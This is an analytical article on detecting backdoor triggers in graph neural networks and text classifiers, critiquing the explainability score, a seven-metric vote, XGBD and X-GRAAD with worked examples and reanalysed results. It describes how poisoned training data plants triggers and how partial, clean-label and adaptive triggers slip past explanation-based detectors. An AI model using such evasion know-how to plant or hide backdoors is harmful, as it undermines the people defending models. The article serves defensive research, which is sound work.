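Fidelity and infidelity both include the model's probability for the original graph, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The explainability score (ES) is therefore the probability of the predicted class given only the mask, minus its probability given everything except the mask. The original graph still affects ES indirectly, because it determines the predicted class and the mask.

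ES therefore lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the edges in the mask support the class better than the remaining edges do. Swapping the two sets of edges reverses its sign. ES doesn't measure the model's confidence in the original prediction, so a graph classified with 0.99 confidence and another classified with 0.55 can have the same ES.

The cancellation works only if the drops keep their signs. Suppose the probability is 0.80 for the whole graph, 0.90 for the mask alone and 0.30 without the mask. The removal drop is 0.50 and the retention drop is −0.10, so ES is 0.50 − (−0.10) = 0.60. Downer and colleagues later tested a version with absolute values, which would give 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

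The cancellation also removes the only probability that the model computed on an unaltered input. Both remaining probabilities come from incomplete graphs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. For the MUTAG molecule that Zheng and colleagues examined, subtracting their two ordinary drops gives an ES of −0.01 for the correct mask and 0.73 for the misleading one. A clean molecule can thus get a high ES because of how the model responds to fragments.

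### Four graphs, two of them with triggers

The following invented probabilities show when ES works and when it fails. All are for the class that the model predicts on the whole graph.

| Input | Whole graph | Mask only | Mask removed | Removal drop | Retention drop | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: triggered, trigger fully in the mask | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| B: clean, spread evidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
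| C: clean, one decisive motif | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| D: triggered, trigger partly in the mask | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

A and B behave as Jiang and Li expect. In A, the trigger determines the prediction almost by itself. In B, each half of the evidence is enough for a moderately confident prediction, so the two altered graphs get similar results. Jiang and Li compare clean graphs to a photograph of a cat, which people can still recognise when something covers the ears or the nose.

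C is a clean graph whose class depends on one motif, a small recurring pattern of edges, that affects ES much as a trigger would. A MUTAG molecule could be such a graph if the model relies only on its NO₂ group. C's ES of 0.73 is far closer to A's than to B's, so C will cause a false alarm if the validation set contains only graphs like B.

In D, the explainer's mask covers only part of the trigger. The part inside the mask and the part outside it are each enough to activate the backdoor, so removing the pixels inside the mask barely changes the prediction. The retention drop is as good as in A, and only the removal drop shows the failure. The leftover trigger pixels in Lin and colleagues' images had the same effect.

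A threshold between 0.73 and 0.87 flags A without a false alarm, but any threshold low enough to flag D also flags both clean graphs. The backdoored graph scores higher in only two of the four backdoored-clean pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. How ES performs in practice depends on how often inputs like C and D occur.

### A threshold at the highest clean score

Jiang and Li set the threshold at the highest ES among the validation graphs. This has a simple consequence for false alarms. Suppose there are $n$ validation graphs, and a new clean graph arrives from the same source. If the $n + 1$ graphs are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then each is equally likely to have the highest ES. Ignoring ties, the new graph causes a false alarm only if it is the highest, so

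$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

The expected false alarm rate is 5% with 19 validation graphs and 1% with 99. These rates don't depend on the distribution of ES or on how well ES detects triggers, so random scores would give the same rates.

The rule is a special case of *conformal* outlier detection, which converts any score into a test with a known false alarm rate. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) ranks a new point's score among the scores of $n$ clean calibration points and divides the rank by $n + 1$ to get a p-value. For ES, a graph that scores higher than every validation graph has rank 1 and a p-value of $1/(n+1)$. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) states that a clean point's p-value is equally likely to take any of the $n + 1$ possible values if the scores have a continuous distribution.

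The rate of $1/(n+1)$ is an average over possible validation sets, but a defender has only one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the p-values of all test points depend on the same calibration set, so if its scores are low, the p-values of all later points tend to be too small. For ES, a validation set with unusually low scores causes too many false alarms for as long as the defender uses it. If the graphs are independent draws, the actual false alarm rate exceeds $r$ when all $n$ validation scores fall below the top fraction $r$ of clean scores, which happens with probability $(1-r)^n$.

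The same reasoning gives the probability of detection. The defender flags a triggered graph only if no validation graph has a higher ES. If the triggered graph outscores 99% of clean graphs, the defender flags it with probability $0.99^n$.

| Validation graphs | Average false alarm rate | Chance that the actual rate exceeds 5% | Chance of flagging a triggered graph that outscores 99% of clean ones |
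|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 8% | 61% |
| 200 | 0.5% | below 0.01% | 13% |

More validation data therefore makes this detector miss more triggers. Each extra graph can raise the maximum but never lower it, and a single clean graph with an ES of 0.90 is enough to make the detector miss A. A threshold at a fixed percentile of the clean scores would avoid this. For example, with 199 validation graphs, flagging every graph that scores above the tenth highest gives an average false alarm rate of 5%. More data would make this threshold more precise without steadily raising it.

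Jiang and Li describe the validation set as small but don't give its size, so their expected false alarm rate is unknown. It can't have been very low on MUTAG, because the version that Downer and colleagues describe has only 188 graphs, and an expected rate of 1% would require more than half of them for validation.

Exchangeability can also fail. If the validation molecules are mostly large and the incoming ones mostly small, their scores can differ systematically even when all of them are clean. The same happens if the defender changes the explainer's settings after choosing the threshold. Ties can also raise the false alarm rate. Jiang and Li's algorithm flags a graph whose ES equals the maximum, although they write that the score must exceed it. This makes no difference for most scores, but if a very confident model gives many clean graphs the same top score, the algorithm flags them all,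 and the false alarm rate can be far above $1/(n+1)$.

### Results on AIDS, Bitcoin and MUTAG

Jiang and Li tested two graph networks, GraphConv and GIN, on the MUTAG, AIDS and Bitcoin datasets. AIDS contains molecules tested for activity against HIV, and Bitcoin contains transactions labelled as legitimate or illicit. Jiang and Li varied the trigger's size, its density and the poisoning intensity. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* defines size as the number of nodes in the trigger, density as the share of its node pairs that an edge connects, and poisoning intensity as the share of training graphs that the attacker alters.

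In one MUTAG setting, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 0.77 to 0.05. The trigger's size was 20% of the average number of nodes per graph, its density was 0.8, and the poisoning intensity was 0.05. The average molecule in Downer and colleagues' version of the dataset has about 18 atoms and 20 bonds, so the trigger would have about four atoms and five bonds, and would be planted in at most nine molecules. Jiang and Li say that the attack success rate fell considerably throughout, including on Bitcoin, and reached 0 in some settings.

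The defence reduced accuracy on clean graphs. On AIDS, with a trigger size of 20%, the drop was 0.04. Jiang and Li consider such losses small and argue that false alarms should do little harm, because if the defender deletes a few edges from a clean graph by mistake, the remaining evidence should still support the right class.

That is true of B, where the predicted class keeps a probability of 0.65 after the deletion, but B has a low ES, so the detector will rarely flag it. The detector is much more likely to flag C, and deleting C's motif reduces the probability to 0.20, which turns a correct prediction into a wrong one. The probability given the mask alone can't exceed 1, so by the formula for ES, a graph with a score of at least $t$ has a probability of at most $1 - t$ without the mask. With two classes and a threshold above 0.5, deletion therefore changes the prediction for every flagged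 graph, so the argument that false alarms are harmless applies mainly to graphs the detector doesn't flag.

Jiang and Li claim low false acceptance and false rejection rates but don't report either. Downer and colleagues later used the explainability score (ES) to search for poisoned training graphs and found an average F1 of only 0.537 against random triggers. Jiang and Li also write that triggered graphs always have extremely high ES, but they analyse some that their detector missed.

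Most of those were sparse graphs, where "sparse" means that the graph has few edges, not that the mask is small. Jiang and Li say that every edge in such a graph matters to the prediction, so trigger edges are hard to distinguish, and the trigger may even be the whole graph. Either alteration also leaves the model with few edges to use, so both probabilities in ES become less reliable. Clean sparse graphs can cause misses elsewhere too. If one loses its class when the mask is removed, it can have a high ES, as C does, and raise the threshold for every other graph.

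The share of misses that were sparse doesn't alone show that sparse graphs are harder to detect. If 80% of all triggered graphs were sparse, about 80% of misses would be sparse even if sparsity had no effect on detection. This is a real possibility for molecules. According to Downer and colleagues' figures, the average molecule in the AIDS dataset has about 16 atoms and 16 bonds, so only about 14% of its pairs of atoms have a bond. Showing that sparse graphs are harder would require comparing the detection rates for sparse and dense graphs, and that comparison is missing.

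### Why a lower attack success rate doesn't measure detection

The fall in the attack success rate from 0.77 to 0.05 gives some indication of how many triggered graphs the detector flagged. The defence changes only flagged graphs, so it can't stop an attack on any other graph. If both rates were measured on the same triggered graphs, the detector must have flagged at least 72% of them, including at least 72 of every 77 on which the attack had worked without the defence.

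The attack success rate uses only triggered graphs, so it does not measure how many clean graphs the detector flags. Suppose the attack works on 77 of 100 triggered graphs. One defence flags 72 of those 77, and deleting edges corrects all 72. Another flags every graph, clean or not, and deleting edges also corrects 72 of the 77. Both reduce the attack success rate to 0.05, although the second defence does not distinguish triggered graphs from clean ones.

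The accuracy on clean graphs gives only a minimum for the false positive rate. If most clean graphs are like B, the defence that flags everything will barely lower accuracy, because the deletions rarely change the predictions. If the comparison is between the same model with and without the defence, a loss of 0.04 on AIDS means that the detector flagged at least 4% of the clean graphs, but the true rate could be much higher. The minimum detection rate comes from MUTAG and the minimum false positive rate from AIDS, so the two can't be combined into a result for one detector on one dataset.

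Attack success can also fall without any detector. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* tests a defence called randomized subsampling, which makes many copies of each graph, keeps a random subset of the connections in each copy, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. On a dataset of Twitter users with a trigger size of 20%, this lowered the attack success rate by 0.39 and clean accuracy by only 0.02. At a trigger size of 30%, it lowered attack success by less than 0.01. The defence treats every graph the same way, so the large fall at 20% is not evidence that it detected triggers.

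In their own experiments, Jiang and Li also found that a small network with 4,611 parameters learned the trigger slowly. Stopping its training at epoch 50, when accuracy on clean graphs had already peaked, would have made the attack almost useless. A network with 27,973 parameters learned the trigger about as fast as it learned the ordinary task.

A rate that stays high is just as hard to interpret, because the detector may have missed the triggered graphs or flagged them and then deleted too few of the trigger's edges. Measuring detection requires counting the flags on triggered and clean graphs before deleting any edges. Deleting the same number of random edges from the flagged graphs would then show how much the explainer contributes to the repair.

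### From grading explainers to grading inputs

Researchers had already used the same difference to evaluate explainers. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021) calls it the Comp-Suff Difference, short for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and uses it to compare methods that select the most important words in a text. Zheng and colleagues study the graph version as $Fid_\Delta$. In both cases, a high average over many inputs counts in favour of the explainer. Jiang and Li instead keep the explainer fixed, compute the difference for each input, and treat a high value as evidence that the input is backdoored.

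The change of purpose matters because the difference depends on the input, the model and the explainer together. On film-review sentences, Chan and colleagues report an average of −0.138 for integrated gradients applied to an ordinary classifier. When they trained a classifier and a word selector together to give faithful explanations, the average rose to 0.189, with almost the same accuracy (93.7% against 93.8%). Both averages came from the same sentences, none of which contained a planted trigger. ES values can therefore be compared between inputs only if the model and explainer stay the same, and even then the explainer may work better on some inputs than on others.

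Zheng and colleagues prove that the difference ranks explainers correctly in an idealised case where the label depends only on whether a fixed subgraph is present, the model is always right, and the explainer returns either exactly that subgraph or nothing. This case resembles a perfect backdoor in which the trigger is the fixed subgraph. But the theorem is about each explainer's average score, not the scores of individual graphs, and it excludes the partial mask that makes the detector miss D.

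The results are mixed outside that case. Zheng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the difference and the damage they had done to a correct mask, where −1 would be ideal. With the GIN, the correlation was −1.000 on BA-2motifs and −0.990 on MUTAG. With the GCN, it was −0.990 on BA-2motifs but only −0.105 on MUTAG, which made the difference nearly useless for judging the quality of a mask there.

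A better explainer wouldn't necessarily make ES a better detector. If it put all of D's trigger into the mask, D's score would rise towards A's, and the defender could detect D. But it would also find the decisive motif in clean graphs where the old explainer missed it, raising their scores towards C's. If any of those graphs were in the validation set, the threshold could rise too.

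## Seven explanation metrics and a vote: the test against the explainability score

Downer and colleagues tested the explainability score (ES) more widely than Jiang and Li had, using six kinds of attack on six datasets, and they counted detections instead of measuring the fall in attack success. To find poisoned graphs in a training set, they computed seven metrics for each graph, including their own version of ES, and flagged the graph if enough metrics looked suspicious. This vote beat ES in nearly all their comparisons. The importance of this result depends on the share of poisoned graphs in the test, and the published figures point to a far larger share than the stated 20%.

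### How much of a trigger graph explainers recover

Their first idea was to look for the trigger in the explainer's output. The first version of the paper, *Securing GNNs* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024), shows one backdoored graph from each of five datasets. In the MUTAG molecule, GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges and no atoms outside the trigger. In a graph from PROTEINS, a dataset of protein structures, it kept five of the six trigger edges and some clean edges. In a citation graph from DBLP, it kept only one trigger edge.

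CaptumExplainer, which applies methods from the Captum library such as integrated gradients, did worse. It kept the whole AIDS molecule, while in the PROTEINS graph it kept the trigger's nodes but no edges. Either outcome would make ES useless, because a mask of the whole graph usually gives a high score and an empty mask a low one, whether or not the graph contains a trigger.

Five graphs are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, and the settings may have contributed to these outcomes. Downer and colleagues gave GNNExplainer's penalty on mask size a weight of 0.0001, compared with 1 for the entropy penalty, so a smaller mask barely improved the objective. They also used their GNNExplainer settings for the other explainers.

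In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) got better results with SubgraphX, the explainer that searches directly for a good subgraph. In their MUTAG examples, its subgraphs closely match triggers of three and four nodes. But they limited each subgraph to four nodes, and their standard trigger size is 20% of the average graph's node count, or 3.6 nodes on MUTAG. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's size could choose such a suitable limit only by luck.

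*DMGNN* (2024) describes a defence based on finding changes that alter the predicted label. It notes that a single graph can have several different explanations, so removing one, even a good one, may leave part of the trigger behind.

### An ES with absolute values

Downer and colleagues define both drops through the distance between the model's output and the graph's label. In the notation used so far, their score is

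$$\mathrm{ES}_{abs} = \big|d(p, y) - d(p^{\setminus R}, y)\big| - \big|d(p, y) - d(p^{R}, y)\big|$$

Here $p$ lists the class probabilities for the whole graph, $p^{\setminus R}$ lists them for the graph without the mask, and $p^{R}$ for the mask alone. The list $y$ has a 1 for the graph's label and a 0 for every other class, and $d$ is the Euclidean distance. With two classes and a probability $q$ for the label, the distance is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-q)$. If the model predicts the label, the score is therefore

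$$\mathrm{ES}_{abs} = \sqrt{2}\,\big(|\mathrm{Fid}^+| - |\mathrm{Fid}^-|\big)$$

The factor $\sqrt{2}$ has no effect on detection, because it multiplies the threshold too. The absolute values do have an effect. In the original ES, the probability for the whole graph always cancels out, but here it cancels only if both drops have the same sign. If both are negative, the result is the original ES with its sign reversed. Two invented graphs show the difference (without the factor $\sqrt{2}$):

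| Whole graph | Mask only | Mask removed | Original ES | ES with absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.95 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

In the second graph, removing the mask raises the label's probability from 0.60 to 0.95, so the mask contained evidence against the label. The original ES is strongly negative, but the new version treats the rise of 0.35 as a fall, so the graph looks suspicious. An explainer that often picks the wrong edges could raise the scores of clean graphs.

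With more than two classes, the distance also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability, so the score can change even when the label's probability doesn't. If the label has a probability of 0.4, the distance is 0.85 when one other class has the remaining 0.6, and 0.73 when two other classes have 0.3 each.

Downer and colleagues also use GNNExplainer to explain each graph's label in the dataset instead of the model's prediction. If the attacker relabelled the graph, this is the target label. A run-time detector doesn't have these labels, and the two explanations can differ whenever the prediction doesn't match the label.

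### Seven metrics with one vote each

The other six metrics come from the graph, the prediction and the explainer's loss curve. GNNExplainer adjusts its edge weights step by step, and Downer and colleagues expect its loss to fall sooner and more sharply when the graph contains a strong trigger.

| Metric | What it measures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability | Higher |
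| ES | The difference between the two drops | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely edges connect the nodes in the explanation | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies within the explanation | Different from clean graphs |
| Degree variance | The same for the whole graph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss falls fastest | Earlier |
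| Curvature | The height of the loss at that step, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Higher |

Some of these expectations depend on the trigger. If the explanation contains exactly four fully connected nodes, each node has three edges, so the subgraph degree variance is zero. When triggers had only two nodes, Elbow and Curvature moved in the opposite direction to the one in the table. Downer and colleagues therefore express these two metrics as distances, in standard deviations, from the average clean validation graph.

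Prediction confidence and degree variance need no explainer. In the AIDS and PROTEINS examples in the paper's first version, these two metrics separated the poisoned graphs best, while ES did poorly. A successful vote is therefore not necessarily evidence that explanations help.

A metric counts as a vote if its value lies above the 75th percentile of the clean validation graphs, or below the 25th percentile for metrics where a low value is suspicious. Downer and colleagues recommend flagging a graph that gets at least two votes. A larger validation set reduces false alarms under Jiang and Li's threshold, which is the highest clean score, but not under a percentile threshold.

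Each metric alone would thus flag about 25% of clean graphs. If the seven metrics were independent, the probability that a clean graph gets at least $k$ votes would be

$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{j=k}^{7} \binom{7}{j}\, 0.25^{\,j}\, 0.75^{\,7-j}$$

This gives a false alarm rate of 87% for one vote, 56% for two, 24% for three and 7% for four. In a training set of 800 clean and 200 poisoned graphs, requiring two votes would flag about 444 of the clean ones. The real metrics aren't independent, since Elbow and Curvature come from the same loss curve and three others use the same explanation. If all seven always agreed, the false alarm rate would be 25% for any number of votes. The clean training graphs may also differ from the validation graphs, because the model has trained on the training graphs and may be more confident about them.

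### XGBD scores only what the mask can do alone

The second baseline, after ES, is Guan and colleagues' own detector, XGBD. It also searches a training set, but without using a clean validation set. Guan and colleagues start from the finding that in image classification, a network's loss falls faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones early in training. On graphs, the gap was too small to separate the two reliably. When they selected the 10% of training graphs with the lowest loss after one epoch, only 29% of those from AIDS were poisoned, and 38% of those from ENZYMES, a dataset of protein structures in six classes.

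XGBD tries to widen that gap in four steps:

1. The defender trains a model on the suspect data with a modified objective, $L_{trap} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - \gamma)^2\big]$, where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss on one graph and $\gamma$ is 0.5.
2. SubgraphX extracts a small subgraph from each training graph.
3. The defender adds every node next to that subgraph, in case the explainer missed part of the trigger.
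4. The model runs on the enlarged subgraph alone. The defender flags the graph if the loss for its label is at most 0.00001.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, so the model has to give the label a probability of at least 0.99999 from the subgraph alone. XGBD therefore uses a version of the retention test but no removal test. A clean graph with one decisive motif can pass this retention test as easily as a graph with a trigger.

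Guan and colleagues expect the first step to hold the loss on clean graphs near 0.5, while the loss on triggered graphs, which are easier to learn, drops below it. The objective doesn't favour that outcome, because it penalises a loss of 0 as much as a loss of 1. Their test of the components suggests this step matters little. Scoring the explainer's subgraph instead of the whole graph raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.92, adding neighbours raised it to 0.93, and modifying the objective to 0.94. The last two gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

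Guan and colleagues compared XGBD with ES and with anti-backdoor learning, which looks for unusually low training losses and uses no explanations. They poisoned 10% of the training graphs with three attacks. Averaged over those attacks, the AUROCs were:

| Dataset | ES | Anti-backdoor learning | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| AIDS | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ENZYMES | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

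The AUROC of ES ranged from 0.54 to 0.66 across the nine combinations, so ES ranked poisoned graphs above clean ones only somewhat more often than chance. On MUTAG its accuracy was between 0.44 and 0.64, while a detector that never flags anything would have scored about 0.90. The AUROCs are better evidence against ES, because they don't depend on its threshold or on the share of poisoned graphs. But they may not fully apply to the original method, because Guan and colleagues computed ES with GNNExplainer, while Jiang and Li used integrated gradients. ES was also a baseline that Jiang and Li hoped to beat.

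XGBD's explainer, SubgraphX, is slow. It took about 26 seconds per graph on MUTAG and 88 on ENZYMES, while PGExplainer took about one second on either dataset. XGBD's AUROC with PGExplainer was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with SubgraphX.

### ES against the vote

Downer and colleagues used the following attacks. The scores for ES and the vote are average F1 scores. The vote's score for each attack comes from its best setting, which required between one and three votes.

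| Attack | Where the trigger goes | ES | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Randomly chosen nodes | 0.537 | 0.795 |
| Clean-label | Only graphs that already have the target label | 0.506 | 0.871 |
| Motif | Small patterns of three or four nodes that resemble natural ones | 0.286 | 0.744 |
| TRAP | Changes computed separately for each graph from gradients | 0.617 | 0.790 |
| LIN | Nodes of low importance | 0.569 | 0.797 |
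| Adaptive | Edges designed to evade the explainer | 0.569 | 0.731 |

With the recommended two votes for every attack, the averages range from 0.707 to 0.797, still well above those for ES.

The vote beat both ES and XGBD in 32 of 34 combinations of attack and dataset. Downer and colleagues say it won 34 of 36, but they left out the motif attack on IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI, two datasets of collaborations between actors, because the attack barely worked there. That leaves 34 combinations, and they report two losses.

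At least one of those wins depends on choosing the number of votes after seeing the results. For the adaptive attack on DBLP, the vote's F1 was 0.697 with one vote required and 0.657 with two, while the better of the two baselines scored 0.689. With the recommended setting, the vote would have scored below that baseline. A defender cannot choose the best setting for each attack, because that requires knowing which graphs are poisoned.

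The vote's two acknowledged losses were both to ES, against TRAP. ES scored 0.786 and the vote 0.711 on IMDB-BINARY, and they scored 0.875 and 0.755 on IMDB-MULTI. Downer and colleagues suggest that TRAP's changes affect explanations unusually strongly in dense social networks. The losses contradict their argument that the vote should do at least as well as ES because it includes ES. Each metric has one vote, so when the rule requires two, a reliable metric can't flag a graph by itself, and two unreliable ones can flag a graph that the reliable one would have passed.

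Among graphs with exactly two votes, ES supplied about an average share of the votes. An equal split among the seven metrics would give each 14.3%, and ES supplied 15.0% for random attacks, 11.7% for adaptive ones and 17.9% for TRAP. Elbow supplied more than ES for every attack except TRAP. These shares count all votes, whether or not they were correct.

The vote's average F1 fell from 0.795 against random triggers to 0.731 against the adaptive attack, and its best result on any dataset fell from 0.911 to 0.859. ES alone averaged 0.537 against random triggers and 0.569 against the adaptive attack, so it didn't get worse, even though the adaptive triggers target the explainer it depends on. The first version of the paper based its averages on 529 random attacks but only 85 adaptive ones, so the adaptive results are less certain.

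The vote was weaker when PGExplainer or CaptumExplainer replaced GNNExplainer. Each supports only five of the seven metrics, and their best F1 scores against random triggers were 0.83 and 0.77, respectively. On IMDB-BINARY neither exceeded 0.61, which is lower than the 0.67 that flagging every graph would give if half the graphs were poisoned.

### How many of the graphs were poisoned

An F1 score is hard to interpret without the share of poisoned graphs in the test. Downer and colleagues say that they poisoned 20% of the training data, but their accuracy figures suggest a different share in the test. When the rule requires all seven votes, it passes almost every graph as clean, so its accuracy is close to the share of graphs that are clean. For random attacks, the accuracy with seven votes is 0.532, which implies that about 47% of the test graphs were poisoned.

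If a share $p$ of the graphs is poisoned, a detector that flags every graph has a precision of $p$ and a true positive rate of 1, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. The table shows both calculations for each attack.

| Attack | Accuracy with seven votes | Implied share poisoned | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.532 | 47% | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.129 | 87% | 0.93 |
| Motif | 0.422 | 58% | 0.73 |
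| TRAP | 0.436 | 56% | 0.72 |
| LIN | 0.516 | 48% | 0.65 |
| Adaptive | 0.550 | 45% | 0.62 |

These shares are approximate because they are inferred from averages over many experiments. But a share of 20% isn't compatible with the clean-label results. With one vote required, the average accuracy is 0.762, so 23.8% of decisions are wrong. If 20% of the graphs were poisoned, correct flags could make up at most 20% of all decisions, and F1 could be at most 0.4/(0.4 + 0.238), or 0.63. Averaging over experiments with very different error rates could raise that limit to about 0.80 at most, but the reported average F1 is 0.871.

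The likely explanation for most attacks is that Downer and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training set and then tested the detector on a more balanced sample from it. The examples in the first version of the paper use 30 clean and 30 poisoned training graphs for four datasets, and 30 clean and 14 poisoned ones for MUTAG. If the sixth dataset, added later, was also split equally, the average poisoned share would be 47%, the same as the share implied for random attacks. Neither version describes a split that would produce 87% for the clean-label attack, and neither links to code that could settle the question.

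A balanced sample would also explain why F1 fell so little when Downer and colleagues halved the poisoning rate to 10%. For random attacks, with two votes required, it went from 0.81 to 0.76. If the tested graphs had included half as many poisoned ones, false alarms would have made up a larger share of the flags, and F1 should have fallen further. The small drop shows that the model learned a detectable trigger from fewer examples, but not that the detector would work as well on a training set with few poisoned graphs.

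For all six attacks, ES has a lower F1 than a detector that flags every graph. It could still be useful, because a rule that flags few graphs can have a low F1 even if most of its flags are right. If ES used the 75th percentile as its threshold, as the vote did, it flagged a quarter of the graphs. Flagging a quarter at random would give an F1 between 0.32 and 0.39, depending on the attack. ES did better than that against every attack except motif, where its F1 was 0.286.

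The vote clearly detects random triggers. With three votes required, its average F1 of 0.795 and accuracy of 0.814 imply a true positive rate of about 0.77 and a false positive rate of about 0.15, which is lower than the 24% expected if the metrics were independent. If 20% of graphs were poisoned, the same rates would give a precision of about 0.57 and an F1 of about 0.65. Both would be lower if fewer graphs were poisoned.

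### Clean-label triggers and a vote without information

The clean-label attack has the highest F1 in the comparison, although its triggers should be hard to detect. The high share of poisoned graphs can account for almost all of that score. If the seven metrics carried no information, and each flagged clean and poisoned graphs equally often and independently of the others, they would flag 87% of all graphs with a threshold at the 75th percentile and one vote required. If 87% of the graphs were poisoned, F1 would then be 0.869, close to the 0.871 that Downer and colleagues report.

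The agreement holds for other thresholds too. The scores below come from Downer and colleagues, who varied the percentile and found that one vote was always the best rule for this attack.

| Threshold | Share flagged without information | F1 without information | Reported F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 99% | 0.928 | 0.933 |
| 60th | 97% | 0.919 | 0.920 |
| 70th | 92% | 0.894 | 0.894 |
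| 75th | 87% | 0.869 | 0.871 |
| 80th | 79% | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| 85th | 68% | 0.763 | 0.786 |
| 95th | 30% | 0.448 | 0.535 |

(The table omits the 90th percentile because, for four of the six attacks, the published value there is identical to the one at the 80th, which looks like a copying error.)

The 87% comes from accuracy figures, not these F1 scores, so the calculation does not guarantee the match. At the default threshold, the vote seems to separate clean-label graphs from clean ones no better than chance. The reported scores are higher at the strictest thresholds, which may reflect a weak signal there. The vote does better on random triggers. With three votes required and 47% of graphs poisoned, uninformative metrics would have an F1 of 0.32, far below the reported 0.795.

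Downer and colleagues say one vote is preferable because clean-label triggers are subtle, so a single suspicious metric is enough to reveal them. The calculation suggests a simpler reason. When nearly all the graphs are poisoned, the rule that flags the most graphs has the highest F1, and requiring only one vote flags the most.

The failure is plausible because a clean-label trigger doesn't have to outweigh evidence for another class, so removing it may change little. The attack was also weak, with a success rate of 0.55 in the test at a 20% poisoning rate. If a model has barely learned the trigger, a faithful explainer should assign it little importance, and neither ES nor the vote can then use the explanation to find the poisoned graph.

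## Combined attribution scores for text classifiers and screen-operating agents

An attribution can be concentrated on one feature without being faithful. Suppose an explainer gives one word of a sentence a score of 0.9 and divides 0.1 among the rest. Deleting that word might lower the class's probability from 0.97 to 0.10 or leave it at 0.97, and the scores would be equally concentrated in both cases. A detector can measure concentration from the scores alone, but testing faithfulness requires running the model on an altered input, as the explainability score (ES) does. Detectors for text classifiers and screen-operating agents differ in how much of this testing they do.

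Backdoor detection from the shape of attributions goes back at least to *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019), which computes gradient heat-maps for every class on clean images and measures three features: sparseness (the sum of the absolute scores), smoothness (how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ) and persistence (how much the bright areas differ between images). It adds the three with fixed weights (1, 1 and 10 for traffic signs) and flags any class whose total is unusually low. In a test where the target label was 20, the weighted sum flagged only that label. Persistence alone also flagged two wrong labels, and neither of the other features flagged any. NeuronInspect uses only clean images to look for a backdoored model and its target label, so it can't determine whether a particular image contains a trigger.

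### One token with most of the attention

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, propose X-GRAAD, which flags triggered texts at run time. The language models they study split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, every token distributes *attention*, a set of weights that add up to 1, over all the tokens in the text. Das and colleagues expect a trigger to receive far more attention than other tokens and to have a far larger gradient. They combine the two as follows:

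$$A_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\bar a_{jk} - 1 \qquad G_k = \frac{\lVert \partial z_c/\partial e_k\rVert}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \partial z_c/\partial e_i\rVert} \qquad \psi(x) = \max_k A_k\,G_k$$

Here $\bar a_{jk}$ is the attention from token $j$ to token $k$, averaged over the whole network, and $n$ is the number of tokens. The attention score $A_k$ is the attention that token $k$ receives minus the average, which is always 1 because each token distributes a total attention of 1. The gradient score $G_k$ compares the length of the token's gradient with the average length, where $z_c$ is the logit of the predicted class and $e_k$ is the vector that represents the token. The anomaly score $\psi$ is the largest product for any token in the text.

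The following invented numbers are for a favourable film review that contains the trigger "cf".

| Token | Attention received | $A_k$ | Gradient length | $G_k$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| charming | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| cf | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.30 |
| crime | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| film | 0.7 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |

The anomaly score is 3.30. A clean, hostile review in which "awful" had the same attention and gradient would also score 3.30, because $\psi$ measures only how far one token dominates the others. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to a token's numbers, which can be quite different from the effect of deleting the token, as in the earlier example of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$.

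The score also depends on the length of the text. $A_k$ can't exceed $n - 1$ and $G_k$ can't exceed $n$, so the highest possible score is 20 for five tokens and 9,900 for a hundred. A short text therefore can't look as anomalous as a long one can, although the same threshold applies to both.

For most models, Das and colleagues set that threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on clean validation texts, so about 5% of clean texts should cause a false alarm. For ALBERT, a compact model that reuses the same weights in every layer, they use the 65th percentile, which implies about 35%. They explain that ALBERT's scores are lower and less spread out. But a percentile already adjusts to the spread of the clean scores, so the likelier reason is that ALBERT's triggered and clean scores overlap more. They also say that the 65th percentile is close to one standard deviation above the mean, but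 for a normal distribution that point is the 84th percentile. (The 68% they cite is the share within one standard deviation on either side.)

### Garbling the suspicious token

When X-GRAAD flags a text, it inserts or replaces one or two random characters in the most suspicious token, and the model's classification of the altered text becomes the final prediction. This resembles a removal test, but X-GRAAD does not use the result to decide whether to flag the text. It could do so with almost no extra computation, because it already has the model's output before and after the change. If the prediction stayed the same, a false alarm would be easier to recognise, though a clean review whose classification depended on "awful" would still look suspicious.

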